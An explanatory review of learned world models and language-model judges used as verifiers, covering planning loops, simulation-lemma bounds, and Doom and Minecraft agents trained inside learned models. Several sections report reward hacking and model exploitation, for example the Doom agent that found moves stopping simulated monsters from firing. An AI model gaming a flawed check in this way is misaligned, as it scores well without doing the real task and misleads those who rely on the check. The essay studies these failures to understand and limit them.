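# Learned simulators and language-model judges as substitutes for hand-built verifiers

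## What a verifier is, and what it would mean to learn one

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer, plan or sequence of actions succeeds. AI systems that plan or train by trial and error depend on verifiers because they can't improve without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. People have built good verifiers in a few fields: proof checkers in mathematics, test suites in programming and physics engines in robotics. Most human activity has nothing comparable. For example, nobody has written a program that can reliably tell whether a business plan or a peace proposal would succeed.

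Researchers have therefore started to train substitutes. Some are world models, which learn from data to predict what happens next, given the current state and an action. Others are judges, learned models that score an outcome, an answer or a recorded attempt. How well these substitutes can replace hand-built verifiers affects which tasks AI agents will do reliably, including some that people don't want them to do well.

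### Two kinds of error

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a failure, and complete if it never rejects a success. If S(x) is the set of attempts that solve task x, and V(x, y) is the verdict on attempt y, then soundness means that V(x, y) = yes implies y ∈ S(x), and completeness is the converse. Neither property is much use alone, because a procedure that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

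Proof checkers come closest to accepting every correct solution and rejecting every incorrect one. Lean, for example, checks that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Barring bugs, it rejects every invalid proof and accepts every valid one written in its own language. But someone has to translate the theorem into that language first, and if they mistranslate it, Lean will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated version. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes this translation as a challenge in itself.

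A unit-test suite compares a program's outputs with the expected ones on a list of inputs, so it is only partly sound. A sorting function can pass twenty tests and still fail on lists with repeated entries if no test includes such a list. The suite can also be incomplete, for instance when a test requires an exact error message that the task never specified. Programmers still rely on tests, and they produce a great deal of working software that way.

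A physics engine is a hand-built simulator that computes how objects move from equations people wrote. It becomes a verifier once someone adds a goal test, such as whether a box ends up on the shelf. The verdict applies to the simulated box, and a real box may slide more easily. Any guarantee of soundness covers only the task as the verifier represents it.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that later steps build on a wrongly accepted one, whereas after a wrong rejection the system can often just try again. The planner in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) takes advantage of this difference by using inference rules that never assert a falsehood but miss some truths. As a result, it makes extra queries and loses some good plans, but doesn't let a bad one through. However, in some of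 the cases that Balcan and colleagues work out, allowing one more false acceptance removes arbitrarily many false rejections.

Verifier coverage is the set of tasks for which a usable verifier exists and requires an acceptable amount of resources. The verifier need only be usable, not sound, because requiring soundness would exclude most software testing. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes the present trade-off between program-based checks, which often fail to cover realistic reasoning tasks, and language-model verifiers, which may be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hybrids that run the tests first and then apply a learned judge to matters such as style or safety.

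### A language model proposes, an external verifier decides

Generate-and-test is an old AI design in which one component guesses and another checks. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed it as the right way to use language models for planning. They argued that a language model cannot plan or verify plans by itself but is a very good source of guesses.

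In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan, which a set of critics then evaluates. Hard critics check correctness, including whether each action's conditions hold when it is due and whether the timing and resources are feasible. Soft critics rate style or fit with the user's preferences, and a language model may fill that role. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, the model writes another plan, and this repeats until every hard critic accepts. Any soundness the system has therefore comes from the hard critics, while its completeness depends on whether the language model ever proposes a plan that works.

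The group's experiments illustrate both halves. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the instances of Blocks World, a toy block-stacking problem. When VAL, a program that validates plans against a written list of actions and their effects, returned the errors it found to the model, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds. On a version that disguises the names of actions and objects, the loop reached only about 10%, because the model seldom proposed a plausible plan. Every plan the loop accepted had still passed VAL. In a graph-colouring experiment, self-criticism did worse than no criticism, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings it had produced and finished with wrong ones. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

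The design still requires someone to build the verifier. A simulator can replace it, but according to the paper, "someone has to write that simulator too". Later applications support this point. *SokoBench* (2026), which tests reasoning models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, gives them a formal description of the game that people wrote and verified. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) takes a similar approach for robots, and its verifier needs a formal definition of the problem. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), which covers trips, meetings and calendars, guarantees that every returned solution has passed its critics, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the critics.

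The group's position has changed since 2024, mainly in where it places the verifier. Much as before, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired a sound verifier in a loop with OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning model" that writes long intermediate text before it answers. In their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) treat the training of such models as the same loop moved to an earlier stage. The model generates answers to synthetic problems, external checkers mark them, and training shifts the model's parameters towards the answers that passed. They ask who does the verifying in any generate-and-test system, "and with what guarantees", and maintain that trust in a solution should come from checking the solution itself.

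In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati grants that the newest systems achieve remarkable things, and he credits part of their success to ordinary software that surrounds the models and checks their output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the other side. Asked whether Lean had helped with the company's proof on the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he replied that the model reasons as a human would, and humans do not use Lean. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model that needs no checker while it works may still have gained its skill from checkers that its developers used in training. Many such checkers exist for mathematics.

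### The argument and the reply

One can extend this line of thought into a prediction about AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves:

1. An agent plans reliably in a domain only if a verifier checks its plans there, either as it works or during its training.
2. Dangerous open-ended tasks have no cheap, sound verifier.
3. Language-model agents will therefore be unreliable at dangerous open-ended tasks.

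The opening premise generalises Kambhampati's position, and the rest goes beyond the LLM-Modulo paper. "Open-ended" tasks here have no fixed list of moves and no clear end point. Examples are a long campaign of fraud or the takeover of an institution. Success depends on how other people respond, and nobody has written down the rules for that. Real trials are slow, expensive and visible, and often can't be repeated.

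Software engineers get by with unsound tests, so it is much more plausible that reliable planning requires a decent verifier than a perfectly sound one. But then the argument depends on the claim that dangerous open-ended tasks lack even a decent verifier, which is stronger than premise 2.

The reply disputes this stronger claim, because perhaps nobody has to write the missing verifier if a model can learn it. Balcan and colleagues present learned verifiers as a promising alternative for the many areas formal methods do not reach. Even the LLM-Modulo paper allows, in a footnote, that language models could be trained to verify plans if one gave up guarantees of soundness. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), one language model criticises another's plans for household chores in plain language and finds a high share of the errors without formal methods.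 Against the reply, *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-critique made planning worse and a sound external verifier produced the gains. Kambhampati also doubts one popular version of the reply. He thinks the video-only approach to world models is the wrong bet, according to the episode description of a podcast interview, Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*.

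The number of labelled examples needed to learn a verifier depends on how strong a guarantee is required. Balcan and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that picks from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. Suppose the chosen verifier only needs to be accurate on average, with an error rate of at most ε on attempts from the same source as its training examples, and the learner may fail to find such a verifier with probability δ. Then (1/ε)(log|H| + log(1/δ)) labelled examples are enough. With a million candidates and ε and δ both set to 1%, that is about 1,800 examples.

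Soundness can require far more examples. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of |H|. If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, then in the worst case, learning a verifier that accepts most good attempts and never accepts a faulty one takes a number of examples roughly proportional to |H|. Open-ended tasks look more like the second case, since there are usually many ways to succeed at them. The result concerns worst cases in an idealised setting, so it does not rule out a good learned verifier for any particular task, but it suggests that high accuracy on a test sample is much easier to achieve than soundness.

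### Predicting the outcome and scoring it

Checking a plan before anyone carries it out requires predicting its outcome and then judging whether that outcome counts as success. If M(s, y) is the predicted outcome of carrying out plan y from state s, and J(x, o) is the score of outcome o for task x, the whole check is V(x, y) = J(x, M(s, y)). When the outcome already exists, as with a finished essay, only J is needed.

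*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly distinguishes a world model, which describes how things evolve, from a planner, which pursues an objective. It warns that conflating them hides whether the dynamics or the objective was wrong. Some systems make this separation explicit. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent in text-based simulated worlds samples several candidate actions. A world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and a separate critic estimates the chance of success from there.

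Suppose someone asks a robot to fold a crumpled shirt. The robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, proposes a minute of gripper movements. A video world model generates the frames a camera would record if the robot made those movements, and a judge labels the last frame "folded" or "not folded".

Suppose the gripper would close a centimetre short of the hem. The real cloth would stay on the table, but the generated video shows it rising with the gripper and ending up as a neat rectangle, perhaps because nearly every training clip of this motion showed a successful grasp. The judge reads the last frame correctly and so wrongly counts the attempt as a success. Researchers use the term "over-optimism" for this tendency of learned models to show failed attempts as successes.

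Now suppose the video is accurate, but one sleeve ends up bunched underneath, where the camera cannot see it. The prediction is fine, but the judge accepts a badly folded shirt. The judge can also reject a good attempt, if the video model shows the cloth slipping from a grasp that would have held. Errors in the two parts can cancel out, so a high rate of correct verdicts does not show that both parts work. Replacing the video model with a physics engine would fix only the prediction, and someone would still have to specify what "folded" means.

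### What people use the check for

How good a learned check has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is ranking finished policies. For example, a laboratory with five shirt-folding policies may only want to know which to try first on the real robot. The check can then overrate all five, as long as it overrates them by about the same amount and was not used to develop any of them.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that choosing among candidate plans requires an accurate ranking of the relevant actions, and replanning fast enough that the robot does not act on stale observations. Suppose an agent keeps proposing plans until one passes a check. If a fraction p of the proposed plans would succeed, and the check accepts a fraction c of the good plans and a fraction a of the bad ones, the agent will return a good plan with probability pc / (pc + (1 − p)a). With c = 1 and a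 = 5%, that probability is about 95% when half of the proposals are good, but about 17% when one in a hundred is, so the same check is much less useful on hard tasks. This calculation assumes that a stays constant, but Balcan and colleagues warn that an agent revising its attempts after each rejection may start to produce attempts unlike the verifier's training data.

The most demanding use of a check is as a training target, where its verdicts repeatedly change the policy itself. Kambhampati and colleagues speak of compiling the verifier's signal into the model, which is attractive when the verifier is sound. *Governance Records as Supervision*, for example, keeps the plans that VAL accepted as training examples for a specialist model. With a learned check, training also compiles the check's mistakes into the model. A shirt-folding policy might learn to stop just short of the hem, because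 the video model rewards it for that and the motion is easier.

Anyone who relies on a learned check in one of these ways needs to know three things about it. The first is its fidelity, or how closely its outcomes match those of the real system. Measuring fidelity requires a reference environment, either the real system or a simulator that researchers already trust. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to be sufficiently faithful only in what affects decisions. For the shirt, the model has to capture the grip on the hem but can ignore the pattern on the wallpaper.

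Another property of a verifier is how exploitable it is. A check can be accurate on ordinary attempts and still have weak spots that a search or a training run will find. Model exploitation is when a policy scores well in the learned model through behaviour that does worse in reality. Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well on a flawed measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

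Another problem is compounding error, which arises in rollouts, where a model uses each prediction as the input to the next. At ten frames a second, with one prediction per frame, a minute of shirt folding takes 600 predictions. If the model misplaces a sleeve in the fifth second, it has to predict the remaining 55 seconds from the wrong sleeve position.

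## Why small model errors grow, and why an optimiser finds them

The theory of compounding error and model exploitation uses a standard description of decision-making, the Markov decision process. A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the shirt and the gripper. An action is what the agent does in that state. The transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. A world model approximates the real transition probabilities. Each step earns a reward, here a number between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the average total reward it earns.

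Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. This has the same effect as ending the task with probability 1 − γ after each step. The task would then last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, a number called the effective horizon, h. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Because no step earns more than 1, h is also the highest value any policy can have.

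### From a wrong prediction to a wrong value

For a given state and action, the total variation distance between model and reality is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Let δ be the largest such distance for any state and action. If δ = 0.01, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability in a single step. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, shows that if the model has the rewards right, a policy's value in the model differs from its real value by at most γδh².

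The horizon is squared because a rollout of about h steps has about h chances to diverge from the real trajectory, each with probability up to δ, and once it has diverged, the model can get the reward wrong at each of the roughly h remaining steps.

This limit is too pessimistic for long horizons. Lobel and Parr (*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, 2024) point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a further δ of probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. The largest possible value error is then δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1)), which is close to the old limit when δh is small but never exceeds h.

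No smaller limit would be correct, as they show with a two-state example. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1. In the model, it slips with probability δ per step into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. For δ = 1%, the two limits compare as follows:

| Effective horizon | Original limit, as a share of the highest possible value | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
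| 10 steps | 9% | 8% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

The error grows more slowly when only the final outcome counts, as with a verifier's yes or no. The predicted chance of success is then off by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t after t predictions, which is roughly δt while that number is small. The minute of shirt folding takes 600 predictions, so with δ = 1% the error could be as large as 99.8 percentage points, and the verdict might be worthless. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points requires a δ of about one in 12,000.

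These are all worst cases, and in some systems errors hardly grow at all. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the model starts it in slightly the wrong place. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to 1 mm, and the real system multiplies any existing error by at most L per step. If L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 mm, however long the rollout, though in a grasp even 10 mm can decide the outcome. If L = 1, the total can reach 600 mm after 600 steps, and if L = 1.1, it can pass a metre within 50 steps. A policy can also damp errors itself, for instance by watching the hem and correcting the gripper's position.

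The simulation lemma doesn't account for damping because total variation treats a near miss as a complete miss. If the real sleeve is certain to land in one place and the model always puts it 1 mm away, total variation counts that as the largest possible error. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) considers a measure that accounts for the size of the miss. That measure requires an assumption about how smoothly value changes from state to state, which the paper says is generally impossible to verify in its setting.

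### When the model and reality rank policies differently

An optimiser compares many policies, so it depends on the model to rank them correctly. Under Lobel and Parr's limit, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the value error. If that error could be half of the highest possible value, the limit allows a shortfall as large as the highest possible value, and so guarantees nothing.

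*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by ranking. Let W_real(π) be the value of policy π in reality and W_model(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

W_real(π) > W_real(π′) and W_model(π′) > W_model(π).

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like progress in the model and is a step backwards in reality.

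The definition adapts one of reward hacking from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). That paper keeps the environment fixed and compares the true reward function with a proxy. The two functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In a check that first predicts an outcome and then judges it, exploitation comes from errors in the prediction and hacking from errors in the judgement.

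Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom equally makes the proxy unhackable, because it then never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. So a measure that omits the kitchen can still be safe, at least when the robot has only eight possible choices.

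### Why exploits nearly always exist

Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is always hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for transition models. The result holds for any set of policies that includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The set of all nearly optimal policies meets this condition, so excluding bad policies does not avoid the problem.

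At any policy, there is a direction of adjustment that raises its value fastest in the model, and one that raises its value fastest in reality. If the two directions differ, some adjustment raises the policy's value in the model but lowers its real value. Suppose a folding policy has two settings, speed and reach. In the model, value rises by 3 for each unit of speed and by 1 for each unit of reach, while in reality it rises by 1 and 3. Adding a unit of speed and removing a unit of reach then gains 2 in the model and loses 2 in reality. If the two directions agree at every policy, the model and reality rank all policies the same way.

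Proving this for world models took new mathematics. Skalse and colleagues' proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of the rewards, but value depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. The newer proof uses the fact that value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. This implies that if the two directions agree throughout one small region, they agree everywhere.

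The theorem proves that exploits exist, but not that an optimiser will find them. In the example, an optimiser that followed the model's steepest direction would add three units of speed for every unit of reach. Each such step would raise the real value too, by 6, so the optimiser would miss the exploit.

Optimisers find exploits because they select for high scores, and some scores are high because of model errors. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the model's errors about their values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the top score will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, even though the model has no overall bias.

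Training makes this worse by moving the policy away from the data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a model on data from one policy and measured the model's error as they optimised the policy further. The error rose as the new policy diverged from the old one, but more slowly when the model had more training data. For reward proxies, Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true and proxy rewards first rise together, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Early success in training is therefore poor evidence that further training is safe.

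The theorem also covers only finite sets of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues leave continuous or partly hidden states, which a robot with a camera has to handle, to future work. Their definition counts every reversal, however small, and they call it "arguably too strict", partly because it counts good behaviour that the proxy undervalues. Their example is a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change but is very unlikely to discover how.

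*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues instead for a definition with a threshold. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This better matches a laboratory's concern that training against the check will leave it with a worse robot than it started with.

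Choosing among a few finished policies also differs from training. Skalse and colleagues showed that for almost any finite set of policies, some proxy reward ranks them differently from the true reward but still can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found no matching guarantee for transition models. Its counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible model ranks its three policies in the same order.

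### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are unavoidable, one can ask how long a horizon keeps them small. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. Setting Lobel and Parr's limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives

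H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

As long as the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

If ε = 1, the most reward a single step can earn, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for a model with δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for one with δ = 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

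Part of that increase in required accuracy comes from holding ε fixed. A single step's reward is 9% of the maximum over 11 steps but only 1% over 101, so the same tolerance is stricter for the longer plan. If the tolerance is instead a fixed share of the maximum, such as 10%, a horizon ten times as long requires only about ten times the accuracy.

The guarantee is exact for the worst possible pair of model and reality, but it can be far too cautious for a particular pair, so δ alone is a poor guide to how exploitable a model is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares several small examples with an effective horizon of 10. In one, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. In another, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. In a third, δ was 0.14 and the tested policies had the same ranking in the model as in reality.

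A more serious problem for learned simulators is that δ is the worst error over all states and actions. Nobody can measure that for a video world model, because it would require testing every action in every scene, including the strange ones that only an optimiser would try, and knowing the true probability of every possible outcome. Researchers can measure the average error on test clips, but the average is a poor guide to the worst case. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single scene, δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. The formula shows how accuracy and horizon trade off, but researchers can't use it to certify a video model.

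### What the remedies assume

The standard remedies replace this worst-case error with something researchers can estimate or control. Janner and colleagues use the average error on the states the policy visits. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), uses only short model rollouts. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits. Next, the model predicts a few steps under the current policy from randomly chosen stored states, and the policy trains on those predictions. The agent then collects more real data, the model trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

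On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from rollouts that lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. At 200 steps the model was still fairly accurate, but the policy learned less well than with shorter rollouts, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy's scores in the model tracked its real scores closely, and across the test environments the model tended to underestimate the real scores. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

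The theory supports short rollouts less strongly than the experiments do. Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' first guarantee for short rollouts is strongest at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model at all. They could justify a positive length only by adding their measurements of how slowly the model's error grew as the policy changed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

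MBPO needs real states close to those the new policy will meet, and a separate learned estimate of everything that happens after the last predicted step. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model-generated steps often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times in training, but the real ones remain essential as anchors. MBPO is less useful for checking than for training, because five-step rollouts can improve a folding policy but don't show whether a particular plan ends with a folded shirt.

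Another remedy penalises the agent where the model is uncertain, which helps when the agent has only a fixed set of recordings to learn from. In MOPO, Yu and colleagues train the policy on the reward r − λu, where u estimates the model's error for each state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is at least as large as the true error everywhere, a policy's penalised value in the model never exceeds its real value, so a good score can be trusted. The proof assumes that such a u is available, but in practice Yu and colleagues estimate it from the learned model's predicted variance, which is not guaranteed to be large enough.

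*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. It treats a state and action as known only if it can guarantee that the model's error there is below a threshold. Any other state and action sends the agent to a state labelled HALT, where it receives a large penalty. MOReL achieved the best results on 12 of 20 standard benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. Its guarantee still contains the error threshold multiplied by the square of the horizon, plus a term for how soon the best policy would reach an unknown state and action. More recordings of the same behaviour shrink the first term but do little to reduce the second. Yu and colleagues' softer penalty may have an advantage because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

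*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots. Such penalties work only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. But models trained on the same clips, nearly all of successful grasps, may all confidently predict success for a grasp that would fail. Because their predictions agree, the policy would receive no penalty for exploiting the error.

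A simpler precaution is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the model has the most training data. This assumes that the recordings already contain nearly everything a good policy needs. Yu and colleagues object that recorded behaviour is usually far from optimal and the new task may differ from the recorded one. The inevitability theorem still applies to small departures from known behaviour, although reversals among very similar policies will usually be small.

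The most direct remedy is fresh real data. If a policy exploits a model error, running the policy in the real world exposes the error, and the next round of training can correct it. This requires real trials that are affordable, safe and repeatable. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) lists cases where they are not, including near-accidents in driving and rare economic events.

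Their alternative is to ask people which of two imagined rollouts looks more physically realistic, and to train the model on the answers. People have to judge realism rather than success, because someone judging success might prefer a rollout in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. Each answer carries little information. In tests on small puzzles, where a program with the true rules supplied the answers, learning from scratch took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 ordinary training examples. Repairing an existing model took far fewer when the questions concentrated on transitions where its predictions were uncertain. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at obvious violations of physics. A viewer would notice a sleeve passing through the table, but might well miss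 a grasp that should have failed by a centimetre.

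## Agents trained inside learned models: Doom, Minecraft and a humanoid robot

The theory shows that exploits nearly always exist, but only experiments can show which ones a policy finds and how hard they are to remove. In an early experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent to play a small part of the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game, then tested it in the real game.

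### An imitation of Doom

In this part of Doom, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict, from those numbers and the player's move, the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. Together the two networks could stand in for the game. The policy had only 1,088 parameters and learned through an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many slightly different versions and builds on the ones that survive longest.

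The final agent averaged about 1,100 steps in the real game, so a policy can learn a real skill without practising in the real environment. In earlier runs, though, the agent had found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. Movement has neither effect in the real game. The agent could also read the predicting network's internal state, an advantage no human player has. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, concludes that an agent in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

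Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. Their network predicts a range of possible next frames, including some in which a monster fires and some in which it doesn't. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model picks the less likely ones. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
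|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Moving at random scores about 210 in the real game. The agent trained at the lowest temperature did no better, despite its nearly perfect score in the model. At that temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so it didn't need a clever exploit. Almost any policy would have survived, which meant that scores in the model couldn't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

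At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less. Choosing the right temperature required scores from the real game, because 0.10 had the highest imagined score but the lowest real score of the five temperatures.

Recordings of random play were enough here because the task is simple, as Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledge. Random play would be much less use in Minecraft, where players gather materials and build things out of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with it, make a stone pickaxe, mine iron, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and then find a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

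### How Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn inside world models. Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but it needed 1,400 hours in the real game. It also had help, including a list of the items it was carrying and simplified crafting commands. Playing the real game gave it a steady supply of data to correct its model.

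Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed that supply in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and had no contact with the game until they tested it. They chose this restriction because letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is often unsafe. The recordings include the players' mouse and keyboard actions and a log of events, such as mining iron ore.

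Hafner and colleagues first trained a tokenizer, a network that compresses each video frame into about 8,000 numbers and can turn them back into a picture. They hid a random share of each picture, up to 90%, and trained the network to fill in the hidden part. They found that this made the world model's videos more spatially consistent.

The dynamics model came next. It predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions, turning random noise into a frame in four passes. Similar models typically need 64 or more. Using fewer passes lets Dreamer 4 run slightly faster than the game on a single graphics processor.

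Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics model on recordings with a different amount of noise added to each frame. This taught it to predict from an imperfect past, as it must in a rollout. They also had it predict the clean frame directly. The more usual target is the difference between the frame and the noise, but small errors in that prediction can build up over a long video. On a standard measure of video quality, where lower is better, the full model scored 57 with the direct target and 124 with the usual one.

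Hafner and colleagues then added a policy and a reward head to the same network. Given one of 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore", the policy learned to predict the human player's next action, and the reward head learned to predict when the logged event for that task would occur. The reward head is therefore a judge trained on a log that the game's own software could supply.

The task label can influence the predicted actions and rewards, but not the predicted frames. Without this restriction, the model might learn that players trying to mine iron usually find some, and generate iron because the agent is looking for it.

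In the last stage, the policy trained on imagined rollouts, each starting from a moment in the recordings. The policy chose an action, the dynamics model predicted the next frame, and these two steps repeated. The reward head scored the result, and another output, the value head, estimated the rewards still to come after the rollout ended. Training then made the policy more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the value head's estimate, and less likely to repeat the others.

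The size of the surprise does not affect this update. Hafner and colleagues chose the rule so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate training. It may also limit the damage from model errors, since an outcome the model greatly overestimates counts no more than one it slightly overestimates.

The discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. Training inside the learned model could therefore improve skills that take seconds, such as digging through a block or using a furnace, but it gave the agent little incentive to plan a 20-minute expedition.

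One of several precautions against exploitation and drift is a penalty, applied during the imagined practice, when the policy departs from what it learned by imitating the recorded players. The penalty keeps the policy near situations the model has seen.

As another precaution, Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics model only on clips chosen at random from the recordings. They wanted to avoid "optimistic generations", the same over-optimism as in the shirt-folding example. The random clips made up half of the training data. The other half showed players completing one of the tasks, and the policy learned to imitate these successful clips.

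The model also adds a little noise to the earlier frames whenever it generates a new one, so that small mistakes in those frames matter less. Hafner and colleagues did not report how the agent performs without each precaution, so it is hard to say which precautions the results depend on.

### What the Minecraft results show

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. They ran the same test on the agent as it was before the imagined practice, when it had only learned to imitate:

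| Item obtained | Imitation only | After imagined practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The 90% success rate for the stone pickaxe is weak evidence that practice inside a model helps, because the agent could already do nearly as well by imitation. Learning to predict video first does seem to help an agent imitate, since one that imitated the same successful clips without that preparation made a stone pickaxe in only 54% of games.

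The iron pickaxe results are better evidence that imagined practice helps. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points, far too large a change to be luck over 1,000 games, and the average time to make a pickaxe fell from 17 minutes to 13. These results come from the real game, so the policy learned skills that work there, even if it may also have learned to exploit errors in the model. Hafner and colleagues don't report success rates in the imagined game for comparison, so the amount of exploitation is unknown.

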